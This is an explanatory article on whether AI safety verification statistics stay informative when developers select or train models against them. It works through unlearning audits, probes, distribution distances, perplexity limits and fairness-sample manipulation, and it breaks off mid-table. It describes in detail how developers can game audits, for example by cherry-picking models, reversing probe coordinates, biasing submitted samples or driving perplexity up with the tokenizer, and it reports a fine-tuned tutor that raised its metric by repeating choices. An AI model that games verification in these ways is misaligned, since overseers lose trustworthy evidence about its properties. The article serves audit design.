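# Which safety verification statistics stay informative when a developer trains against them

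## What does a verification statistic show, and what would it mean for it to survive?

A verification statistic is a number computed from a machine-learning model, its outputs or its data, and compared with a threshold to decide whether the model has some claimed property. The property might be that a hiring tool takes no account of sex, or that a model has forgotten certain medical records. Nobody can observe either of these directly, so auditors compute something they can observe, such as the gap between two groups' selection rates or the success rate of a privacy attack, and infer the property from it. The inference gets harder when the developer has trained the model to do well on the statistic, because a model that lacks the property may then score well too.

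The developer trains the model and makes the claim. The verifier, who may be an auditor, a regulator or a customer, checks it. Such checking is still limited for the largest AI companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reported that most third-party assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. They proposed four levels of assurance and judged the top two not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at the highest level. At the lower levels, an auditor has to trust some of what the developer provides.

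### A model that is supposed to have forgotten

A developer might train a model on many customers' records, receive deletion requests from some of them, and later announce that those records no longer influence the model. Erasing the files does not make this true. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) point out in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* that the information stays embedded in the learned parameters, and that someone who can only query the model can often recover it. The developer has to change the model itself to remove the records' influence, which researchers call machine unlearning. The data to be removed are the forget set, and the remaining training data are the retained set.

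Unlearning is usually judged against the retrained reference, a model that the developer trains from scratch on the retained set alone. That model was not trained on the forget set, so the forget set cannot have influenced it. But training is partly random, because the starting weights and the order of the data vary, so two correct retrainings produce different models. Strictly speaking, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned model cannot be distinguished from a random draw from all the models that retraining might have produced.

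Developers rarely want to retrain because of the cost. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, cite an estimate of over $100 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model to bring it close to the reference, but there is no agreed measure of closeness, and Hayes and colleagues observe that it varies from paper to paper. They also describe the problem with using the straight-line distance between the two models' weights. Reordering the units inside a network can make that distance large without changing the function the network computes. Two retrainings on identical data can also end far apart because they started from different weights, so a developer who had unlearned perfectly could still fail a test based on this distance.

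*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) frames verification as a hypothesis test. The model is f, and g(f) is the quantity that the requirement limits, scaled so that the model complies when g(f) ≤ 0. In a fairness audit, g(f) could be the difference between two groups' selection rates minus the permitted tolerance. The verifier does not know g(f), so it uses a decision rule to pass or fail the model based on the evidence it has. It will make two kinds of error, failing some compliant models and passing some that violate the requirement.

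If a verifier presumes compliance until the evidence contradicts it, a pass means only that no contradiction appeared. Sarmasarkar and colleagues built their unlearning audit this way. Their test yields a lower bound on a parameter that measures how far the unlearned model differs from the reference. A high bound refutes the developer's claim at a known level of confidence, while a low bound neither refutes nor proves it. Cen and Alur note that the verifier can also presume non-compliance, which gives the developer a reason to disclose more. Under either presumption, whether a pass supports the claim depends on how often violators pass the same test.

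### What the verifier can see and compute

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, the verifier sends inputs and sees outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as its activations, which are the numbers that a network's units compute on the way to an output. A model's representation of an input is the vector of activations it computes for that input. White-box access lets the verifier inspect the whole model, including its weights, and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

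These levels of access are not fully interchangeable. Cen and Alur argue that training data or code alone establishes little, because the same data and procedure can yield many different models, so the verifier must at least be able to query the finished one. Casper and colleagues warn against relying on queries alone, because a developer who knows the tests can change the model's outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) uses an intermediate level of access. The verifier receives the forget set, some retained records for comparison, and both the original and unlearned models, with access to their representations but not their weights or training logs.

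From whatever it can see, the verifier computes a statistic, usually from one of four families.

- Distribution distances measure how far the unlearned model's outputs or representations, taken as a whole, differ from those of a retrained reference. A small distance counts as a pass.
- Dependence measures, such as mutual information or the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), estimate how strongly two variables go together. Here the two could be a record's representation and whether the record belonged to the forget set.
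- Probe accuracy is the score of a small classifier, the probe, that the verifier trains to read some piece of information out of the representations. Accuracy near chance counts as a pass.
- Membership inference rates come from an attack that guesses, from the model's behaviour, whether a given record was in the training data. For unlearning, the attacker tries to tell forgotten records from records the model never saw, and again a rate near chance is what the developer hopes for.

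A probe or an attack can be a fixed test, whose parameters are all set before the developer finishes training, or a refitted test, which the verifier trains from scratch on the finished model.

### Three degrees of pressure

The developer may ignore the statistic, perhaps because the verifier chose it only after training had ended. Whether the model passes or fails is then a side effect of the developer's other goals.

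A developer can also train several models in the ordinary way, compute the statistic on each, and submit one that scores well. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of selection, which they call "soft manipulation". They consider a developer who tries many defensible training set-ups, discards models noticeably less accurate than the best, and keeps whichever remaining model gives the wanted output. On four standard datasets about credit, income and rearrest, this could reverse the decision in a large fraction of individual cases. On a fifth, it reversed the estimated effect of climate change on extreme wildfires in California. Requiring good results on several metrics at once limited the manipulation but did not prevent it. An auditor with the training data and code would not detect the selection, because the disclosed code does produce the chosen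 model. In their analysis, only a search plan that the developer had registered in advance would expose it.

Suppose a model that has not unlearned passes a test 5% of the time, purely through luck in training. A developer who trains ten such models independently and selects one that passes has a 40% chance of finding one, and with 45 models the chance rises to 90%. Real candidates share data and code, so they are not independent, and the developer would probably need more tries. Still, retraining a small model 45 times takes little compute.

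Under direct training, the developer adds the statistic to the training objective, typically as a penalty to be minimised along with the ordinary prediction error. Every update then pushes the weights towards a better score, so the developer need not wait for a lucky run. The developer must be able to compute the statistic, or something close to it, during training. Chou and colleagues tested a related technique, editing a finished model's parameters by hand, but did not test penalties. They could reverse any single decision in their validation data, with one exception, while keeping a standard error score within 1% of the original. An auditor with the training code would catch such an edit, because the code reproduces the unedited model. The auditor could also see a penalty term in the code, but it may be there for a legitimate reason.

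A statistic is targeted when the developer selects by it or trains on it.

### Survival as a likelihood ratio

How much a pass is worth follows from a principle known as the law of likelihood, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* sets out. A result supports one hypothesis over a rival when the result is more probable under the one than under the other, and the ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the support. The absolute size of either probability is irrelevant. (Classical statisticians reject this as an account of evidence, though the updating below needs only Bayes' theorem.) In the running case the ratio is

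P(pass | the influence is gone) ÷ P(pass | the influence remains).

Multiplying it by the odds that the verifier gave the claim before the test yields the odds after a pass.

Suppose that honest models, which really have unlearned, pass 95% of the time, and violators who ignore the statistic pass 5% of the time. The ratio of the two pass rates is 19, so a pass raises a verifier's confidence that a model is honest from 50% to 95%. If violators instead target the statistic and pass 90% of the time, while honest models still pass 95%, the ratio drops to about 1.06 and a pass raises that confidence from 50% to only about 51%. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough guide that medical researchers use, in which a ratio above 10 is large and often conclusive, and one between 1 and 2 is minimal.

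A verifier will seldom know which violators targeted the statistic, so the mixed cases matter too. They follow from the same assumed pass rates and the same starting belief of 50%:

| Violators that target the statistic | Violators that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief in the claim after a pass | Belief in the claim after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 19 | 95% | 5% |
| One in ten | 13.5% | 7.0 | 88% | 5% |
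| Half | 47.5% | 2.0 | 67% | 9% |
| All | 90% | 1.06 | 51% | 33% |

In the bottom row, a fail is still somewhat informative, because targeted violators fail twice as often as honest models. A pass is almost uninformative, and would remain so even if every honest model passed, because the ratio would rise only to 1.11 and the verifier's belief to 53%.

A statistic survives if this ratio stays well above one when violators have targeted the statistic. Survival is a matter of degree, and it depends on the threshold and the kind of pressure. For example, a test might stay informative when developers use it to select models but not when they train on it. Measuring survival requires models that are known to lack the property and whose developers targeted the statistic. Pass rates for honest methods and for violators who made no effort to pass are not enough. Zhou and colleagues measured survival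 for an accuracy test on image classifiers. The test accepted 96.4% of retrained models and 99.2% of submissions built to satisfy such tests, so a pass counted very slightly against the claim.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) is a precedent for judging a test by the behaviour of the people who take it. In its example, a drug trial costs $10 million and approves 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million on a trial and doesn't run one, so every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 useless drugs for each good one, 56% of approvals then go to useless drugs. The likelihood ratio is 16 in both cases, because the incentives change only who applies, and therefore the verifier's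 starting odds. The paper explicitly excludes hidden actions that affect the trial's outcome. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends this line of work to what companies choose to report as well as whether they take part. By contrast, targeting a statistic raises the violators' pass rate, which shrinks the likelihood ratio itself.

The ratio does not depend on the developer's motive. A developer may target a statistic in good faith, as a training aid. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, a survey of unlearning verification, list a class of unlearning methods that optimise the model against a membership inference attack, on the reasonable assumption that a model that resists the attack has forgotten more. Hayes and colleagues say more broadly that approximate unlearning methods in general optimise, implicitly or explicitly, for some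 average-case metric. Selection can also happen in good faith. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of how equally accurate models come to differ, notes that a developer can unintentionally end up with a model that games a metric by overfitting to it, and Chou and colleagues mention coding agents that game the objective they were given. If the unlearning failed in any of these cases, the model is a violator whose statistic has been under pressure, so it belongs in the denominator.

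*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) deliberately trains a model to do well on a verification statistic. It argues that standard evaluations give users no verifiable evidence of deletion, and adds a training step after unlearning to provide some. The statistic compares the original model with the unlearned one, and the extra step widens the gap between forgotten and retained records to a near-ideal level. A verifier who sees that gap would still need to know how often the same step produces it in a model where the unlearning had failed.

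## Why does training against a statistic make it less informative?

A violator that trains against a statistic might pass because the statistic doesn't measure part of the property, because the model has fit the test sample, or because the developer controls the channel that supplies the verifier's data. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the wrong one may not help at all.

Suppose a verifier checks a medical model for deleted records by measuring how confidently it completes each record word for word. The developer can train that confidence down to the level of records the model never saw, while the model still answers correctly when someone asks about the patient in other words. The test doesn't detect that remaining knowledge, and running it on more deleted records would not help, because the developer trained the model to behave the same way on all of them. The verifier needs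 a different test that measures the knowledge this one misses.

A statistic can also become less informative when a developer fits the sample used to compute it. For example, a membership inference attack might guess correctly 60% of the time over the whole forget set and an equal number of unseen records. The verifier runs it on 100 of these records and passes the model if at most 55 guesses are right. About 18% of such models pass by luck. A developer who knows the 100 records and tries ten such models has an 86% chance of finding one that passes, if their results are independent. The chosen model has only an 18% chance of passing on 100 new records, so fresh data help here even with the same attack.

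A developer controls the channel when it runs the test itself, chooses the input format, or supplies the activations for the verifier's probe. New records and new probes then offer no protection, because their results come through the same channel. The verifier has to take the measurement itself or inspect how the developer produces the number.

### Fixed and refitted tests

Blindness has a simple formal description. Let T(m, f) be how strongly test f points to a violation in model m, for instance the accuracy of probe f on the model's representations. The model passes if the result is no higher than a threshold. A fixed test gives

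T(m, f), with f chosen before training ends.

A refitted test gives

max T(m, f) over all f in F, with the search made after training ends.

F is the class of tests the verifier is prepared to fit, such as all linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the activations with a cut-off. The developer can pass a fixed test f by lowering one number to its passing value, and anything f does not read can stay unchanged. If the verifier refits the test, the developer has to lower T for every f in F, so only what every test in F misses can stay hidden.

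Suppose a representation has two coordinates and covers two equally likely groups. One group has its mean at (1, 1) and the other at (−1, −1), and within each group the coordinates vary independently with variance 1. The best classifier adds the coordinates and checks the sign of the sum, which identifies the group correctly about 92% of the time. A probe that uses only coordinate 1 is correct 84% of the time.

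Now suppose the developer trains against the coordinate 1 probe until the groups no longer differ there. The old probe's accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A probe refitted to the finished model still scores 84%, because it reads coordinate 2, where the groups still differ. Once coordinate 1 is uninformative, the penalty is at its minimum and no longer changes the weights. If coordinate 2 is useful for the model's main task, training on that task will preserve it.

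A better fixed probe would not have solved this. If the verifier had committed to the best classifier, which adds the coordinates, the developer could have reversed the sign of coordinate 2. The groups would then be centered at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the sums would no longer distinguish them, and the probe would score 50% even though the representation had lost no information. A refitted probe would subtract the coordinates and score 92% again.

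Refitting a linear probe can still miss nonlinear differences between the groups. Suppose each group splits evenly into two clusters, one group around (1, 1) and (−1, −1), the other around (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No linear probe can do better than about 59%, but a classifier that uses the sign of the product of the coordinates scores 73%. If a model passes when the probe scores below 60%, this model passes whichever linear probe the verifier fits.

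| Representation | Old probe on coordinate 1 | Old probe on the sum | Refitted linear probe | Best possible classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| No difference in coordinate 1 | 50% | 76% | 84% | 84% |
| Sign of coordinate 2 reversed | 84% | 50% | 92% | 92% |
| Two clusters per group | 50% | 50% | 59% | 73% |

A larger F closes some of these gaps but needs more data. A linear probe on 1,000 activations can almost always classify 1,000 randomly labelled records perfectly, so the verifier has to score it on held-out records. The developer can also refit its own probe throughout training, which trains against a whole class of probes at once.

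### Goodhart's law

The general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's familiar version is too strong if taken literally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Mathematicians have tried to work out when it holds.

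El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error. For a verifier, G would be how fully a model has the claimed property, and M would be a statistic scaled so that higher is better. El-Mhamdi and Hoang represent optimisation as selecting only the candidates with the highest M, and examine what happens to G among those candidates.

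How selection affects the correlation between M and G depends largely on the error's tail, meaning how often very large errors occur. When the goal and the error both follow normal distributions, the correlation among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero, but extremely slowly. Under a power law, huge errors are still rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the error's tail is then thick enough compared with the goal's, the correlation turns negative, and selecting harder on M makes G worse.

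The correlation between a statistic and the property it measures does not show whether the statistic's errors are thick-tailed or normal. For thick-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting less than about the top 49% of candidates can be counterproductive when the correlation is 0.9, and less than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Under their rough bound for normal errors, selection at a correlation of 0.99 could be as strict as about one candidate in 50 billion without becoming counterproductive. So a verifier who knows only that the correlation is 0.99 knows very little about how strict selection can safely be.

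Tails also decide whether a stricter pass mark helps. Suppose that violators have a true level of 0 and honest models a true level of 2, and that the score adds a random error to either. The likelihood ratio of a pass then depends on the error like this:

| Distribution of the error | Ratio with a pass mark of 4 | Ratio with a pass mark of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 720 | about 80 million |
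| Exponential, mean 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Power law, P(ξ > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 | 8 | 2 |

If errors are normally distributed, raising the pass mark makes a pass much stronger evidence that a model is honest, although hardly any honest models will then pass. When errors follow a power law, models that pass a very high mark do so mostly by luck, and honest models pass only slightly more often than violators.

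*On Goodhart's law* uses "weak" for over-optimisation that is merely useless and "strong" for over-optimisation that does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, define the cases by what happens as the threshold on M rises, and add a milder one:

| Case | Correlation of M and G among selected candidates | Expected goal among selected candidates |
|---|---|---|
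| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not specified | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not specified | Falls to its minimum |

In the benign case, M becomes less informative because selecting on it has already left only very good candidates. M can no longer rank these candidates against each other, but it was useful for picking them.

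*On Goodhart's law* mostly assumes that the error is independent of the goal. That is a reasonable picture of a developer who ignores the statistic, and a poor one of a developer who targets it, because targeting produces favourable errors in models that lack the property. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error does, they find that for a high threshold m

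E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (Var G + Cov) / (Var G + Var ξ + 2 Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of goal and error. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and the two are independent, the expected goal is about 0.8m. A covariance of 0.2 lowers that to 0.73m and a covariance of −0.2 raises it to 0.94m. In each case the goal keeps rising with the threshold, so the effect remains benign.

The paper's other example has a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest where the goal is lowest. The expected goal falls towards zero, its minimum, in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where k describes the tail and a larger k means a thinner one. Doubling the threshold m cuts the expected goal to a quarter when k is 3 and to a sixteenth when k is 5. A thinner tail therefore makes the expected goal fall faster, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent case.

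El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a case in which a measure correlates well with the goal, but choosing the candidate with the highest measure gives a poor result. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen. The measure and the goal use the same formula for the user's satisfaction, except that the measure underestimates the drift's strength. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the two correlate at 0.8. The best candidate scores 56,539 on the true goal, while the candidate with the highest measure scores 986 on it, less than 2% as much. El-Mhamdi and Hoang deliberately kept the simulation simple and present it as suggestive rather than compelling.

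All these results describe choosing from a fixed pool of candidates, as a developer does when it only selects among finished models. Training directly on the statistic can produce models that would almost never appear in such a pool, so error tails estimated from ordinary models may be of little use for predicting how the statistic behaves under training.

### A tutoring metric that rose as the tutoring got worse

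An experiment on AI tutors shows what can happen when a model is trained directly against a statistic with a blind spot. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) introduces an index of how well a tutor adapts its teaching to a learner. The tutor reads a short description of the learner and plans five activities. For each activity, it makes five choices, such as how much support to give, with four options for each choice. The index scores each of the 25 choices from −1 to +1 by how well it fits the learner's situation, then averages the scores.

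They first audited Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 2,000 invented learners, where it averaged +0.29. They then fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 589 of these cases to imitate the highest-scoring choices. Thirty-one trained educators rated plans from before and after fine-tuning on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which had changed. On the 30 cases where the original tutor had scored worst, the index rose from +0.05 to +0.42, while the educators' average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03. Their ratings of eight unaltered plans barely changed.

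The index scores each activity separately against a fixed description of the learner, so a plan scores highest when it repeats the best option from each menu in all five activities. After training, the model did this in every case tested. Before training, the same open model had scored about as low as Gemini on the 30 cases and had produced no fully repetitive plans, so the switch of model does not explain the repetition. Many educators complained that the new plans were monotonous, and those who did gave them an average rating of 2.2, compared with 3.2 from the rest.

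Fresh test cases did not expose the problem. On 200 learners not used in training, the fine-tuned model again repeated itself every time, yet it scored 0.42 on the adaptation index, against 0.30 for the untrained version. It also gave all 200 learners the same type of cognitive task, one of the five choices, so it no longer adapted that choice to the learner. The score for that choice fell from 0.24 to 0.04, but gains on other choices outweighed the loss in the average.

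Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz also tried to repair the index. They rescored the plans assuming that the learner makes progress from one activity to the next, so that repetition is no longer the ideal. The trained model's advantage shrank from 0.37 to 0.07 but did not reverse. The repaired index still scored activities one at a time, while the educators were objecting to the sequence. A simple measure of how often a plan repeats the same option did detect the change, rising from about 0.48 to 1. They recommend that, before anyone trains on a metric, developers publish the answer that would get a perfect score. Here that answer would have been one activity repeated five times, which would have made the flaw easy to see.

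The paper concludes that a metric can be valid as a measurement and unsafe as a training target. Its evidence for validity is weaker. Before training, the index spread the 2,000 cases over a range of scores, but the educators' ratings bore no relation to those scores. They gave the 30 lowest-scoring plans 4.46 and the eight highest-scoring plans 4.39. Nine in ten of their ratings were a 4 or a 5, which may have left too little room to show a difference. The size of the later fall in ratings is also uncertain, because the trained model replaced its explanations with stock phrases from its training data, and the educators may have disliked those as well. The collapse into repetition is the stronger finding because it doesn't depend on any ratings.

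### Perplexity as a limit on AI capability

In November and December 2026, AI companies argued in public about a statistic that was not yet under this kind of pressure but might soon be. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of log p).

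A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The average inside the brackets, with its minus sign, is the pretraining loss, so perplexity and the loss carry the same information.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the company's own figures and argued that perplexity should inform shared safety standards. Labs would agree on limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, made a broader proposal on 30 November to limit how far AI may exceed people, and suggested perplexity as the shared measure. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Constantin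 (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Under such a limit, a lab complies by keeping its model's perplexity above the agreed value. The limit is meant to verify that the model is not too capable, so a very capable model that predicts text rather badly would wrongly pass. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But Kaplan argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage that trains a model by rewarding good results.

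The first objection is that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149, respectively, on a general capability index. Using more or newer test text would not reveal that gap, so a limit would need a second measurement, taken on the finished model.

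The sample is a smaller concern here, but not a trivial one. The blogger thezvi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI acknowledged it had used little unseen text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the published curve was an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubted. More text would help settle the question.

How easily a developer can game a statistic depends mostly on the ways it can change the score. Perplexity changes with the training data and the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and the developer chooses both. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme case in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A lab could surely build a highly capable model that never outputs the letter Z. Such a model gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a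 single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite, and it would satisfy any required minimum. An auditor would spot this at once, but Larsen et al. expect that subtler versions exist.

Larsen and colleagues propose having competent auditors read the pretraining code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the developer had obscured. Some cases would still be hard to judge. A lab might change its tokenizer, or start training its models to predict several tokens at once, for reasons unrelated to the limit, and the score would move anyway. Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit because they think auditors would probably notice egregious gaming and labs could then tighten the standard.

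## Do distribution distances still detect violations when the developer minimises them?

Several standard distances between distributions are zero only when the two distributions are identical, so a developer who reduced one of them to zero would have removed every difference. But the verifier can only estimate the distance from samples, and the developer only has to bring that estimate below a threshold. How large a difference can go undetected depends on the distance used, the number of records and who picked them.

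### Five distances

Q is the reference distribution (for example, the outputs of a retrained model), and P is the developer's distribution. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) defines the first four distances below, and *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) defines the fifth.

- Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one event. It runs from 0 to 1. It ignores how far values move, so changing an age from 40 to 41 counts as much as changing it from 40 to 90.
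- Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over draws x from P. It is infinite if P sometimes produces a value that Q never does. Over independent records it adds up.
- Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that records must travel to turn P into Q. It reacts strongly to a few records that move a long way, and hardly at all to many that move slightly.
- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic applies to single numbers, such as scores. At each value it compares the share of P and the share of Q that lie at or below it, and it takes the largest gap.
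- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) relies on a kernel, a function that rates the similarity of two records. Its square is the average similarity within P, plus the average within Q, minus twice the average between them. The kernel's width sets how close two records must be to count as similar. (HSIC is an MMD between two variables' joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.)

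The same change can be large under one distance and negligible under another. The first two rows below follow examples in *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011). The MMD column uses a Gaussian kernel of width 1.

| Change from Q to P | TV | KL | Wasserstein | KS | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values are 0; one in 100 moves to 100 | 0.01 | infinite | 1 | 0.01 | 0.014 |
| An even spread from 0 to 1 gains 100 fine ripples | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.0016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
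| Whole-number ages from 20 to 69, equally common, all rise by 0.002 | 1 | infinite | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.00007 |

A developer who minimised only the Wasserstein distance could leave the ripples in place. *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) connects such differences to the tests a verifier is prepared to fit, because TV, Wasserstein distance and MMD each correspond to the best result that some family of classifiers can achieve. For TV, the only restriction on the family is a cap on the size of the classifier's score. For Wasserstein distance, the score can change only gradually between nearby records, so it cannot follow the ripples.

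### Total variation and the best classifier

Suppose a classifier receives one item, equally likely to come from P or Q, and answers "P" whenever the item falls in some set A. Its accuracy is

½ P(A) + ½ (1 − Q(A)) = ½ + ½ (P(A) − Q(A)).

The best set A makes P(A) − Q(A) as large as possible, and that largest difference is the TV distance. Therefore

best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) / 2.

*Mimic and Classify* (2018) calls this result folklore. It gives 66% for the ripples in the table, although four of the five distances might not have been chosen with that in mind and three of them are close to zero.

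A proven upper bound on TV therefore stays informative whatever the developer optimised. If TV is at most 0.1, no classifier can exceed 55% accuracy, including one fitted or invented after training. Some fairness certificates rely on such a bound.

The limit applies to one item at a time, and a verifier with many items can do better. How much better depends on more than TV distance. *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction* (2018) gives two examples of pairs of coins at a TV distance of 0.01. About 300 flips are enough to tell a coin that never lands heads from one that lands heads 1% of the time with 95% reliability. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 51% of the time takes about 27,000 flips for the same reliability.

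*High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) explains that a trained classifier's accuracy gives only a lower bound on total variation distance (TV), and that the bound equals TV for the best possible classifier. If a verifier's classifier is right 55% of the time, TV is at least about 0.1, but it could be 0.9 if the classifier is poor.

### Why a small estimate proves little

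For continuous data, samples alone cannot give a useful upper bound on TV. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that any 95% upper confidence bound on TV that holds for every pair of distributions must equal 1, the maximum, at least 95% of the time. This is true even if P and Q are identical and one-dimensional, however many records the verifier collects. Two samples of continuous data almost never share a value, so the verifier cannot rule out that P and Q produce entirely different values, which would make TV 1.

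Lower bounds are much easier to get, because the verifier only has to pick an event, such as a score above 0.9, and compare how often it occurs in the two samples. The verifier can therefore use samples to refute a claim that two distributions are close, but cannot confirm the claim without assumptions about the distributions.

TV can be estimated when the data have a limited number of possible values, K, but this takes many records. Hore and Barber cite results showing that a consistent estimate needs many more than K/log K records, and that even distinguishing a TV of zero from some fixed larger value needs on the order of K^(2/3). For a million possible values, these come to about 72,000 and 10,000 records, ignoring constants. A language model might give far more than a million different answers to a question.

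Hore and Barber's solution is to add the same random noise to both samples and bound the TV distance between the blurred distributions. This allows an upper bound without assumptions, but it ignores fine differences. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would reduce the TV distance of the ripples from 0.32 to less than 0.01. A blurred certificate is therefore good evidence only if a violation could not consist solely of differences finer than the blur, and a developer who knows the blur could aim for such a violation. The bounds also lose power when the data have many dimensions, unless the data lie close to a lower-dimensional shape.

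MMD can also miss differences in high dimensions. With a suitable kernel it is zero only for identical distributions, and the error of its estimate does not grow with the number of dimensions. But Reddi and colleagues argue that the quantity to be detected can shrink as dimensions are added. For example, two normal distributions might have means one standard deviation apart in one coordinate and contain only noise in the others. The best classifier ignores the noise and is right 69% of the time in any number of dimensions. But with a kernel width equal to the square root of the number of dimensions, close to a common default, the squared MMD falls from 0.16 in one dimension to 0.003 in 100 and 0.0003 in 1,000. When Reddi and colleagues simulated this case, the test's power fell as dimensions were added for every kernel width they tried. Model representations often have thousands of coordinates,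 so an MMD near zero on a few hundred records is weak evidence that the distributions are the same.

Unlearning researchers nevertheless often treat a failure to find a difference as a measure of success. TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model has to forget facts about fictional authors, has a score called forget quality. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) describes it as the p-value of a KS test that compares the unlearned model with a retrained reference, so a high p-value counts as good forgetting. The test uses a truth ratio for each question, which is the average probability of several wrong answers divided by the probability of a paraphrased right one.

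With n questions and a largest gap of D between the two models, the p-value is roughly 2 × exp(−nD²). A gap of 0.1 gives 0.27 with 200 questions, 0.04 with 400 and 0.0001 with 1,000. The model is equally far from the reference each time, so a developer with a small forget set can get a good score even if the model hasn't forgotten much. The score also depends on the wording of the right answer. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score changed significantly when the test used the original answers instead of paraphrases.

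### Auditees that choose their own sample

Fairness auditing has produced the most direct tests of whether distribution distances still detect violations when someone minimises them. In a typical audit, a company gives an auditor a sample of its records and decisions, and the auditor computes a fairness measure on it. If the company picks the sample, it can pick one in which its decisions look fair. An authority that suspects this can use a distribution distance to check whether the sample resembles the company's full data.

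*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) simulated a lender whose approval rates differed by 20 percentage points between two groups. The lender published 200 of its 1,000 cases, chosen to make the gap small while staying close to the full data in Wasserstein distance. The gap in the published cases was below 10 points. The detector had 200 independent applicants for comparison and knew that income was the only feature that mattered. At the lender's best setting, KS tests rejected the chosen samples only about 5% of the time, the same rate at which they reject honest random samples. A pass on any one of these tests therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it gave almost no evidence that the sample was honest.

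That detector had no access to the lender's decisions for its comparison group. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the authority the company's full dataset, including every decision. The authority runs seven tests on the submitted sample. Six use KL divergence, Wasserstein distance and MMD, each applied once to the complete records and once to only the protected attribute and the decision. The seventh is a KS test on the decisions. The authority rejects the sample if any test is significant at the 5% level.

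The fairness measure is the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower group's rate of positive decisions by the higher group's. It is 1 when the rates are equal, and US guidelines often treat 0.8 as the minimum. Lafargue and colleagues trained a neural network on each of seven datasets and built samples in eight ways, drawing 100 samples for each target ratio. They recorded the highest ratio that passed all seven tests.

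| Dataset | True ratio | Highest undetected, 10% sample | Highest undetected, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
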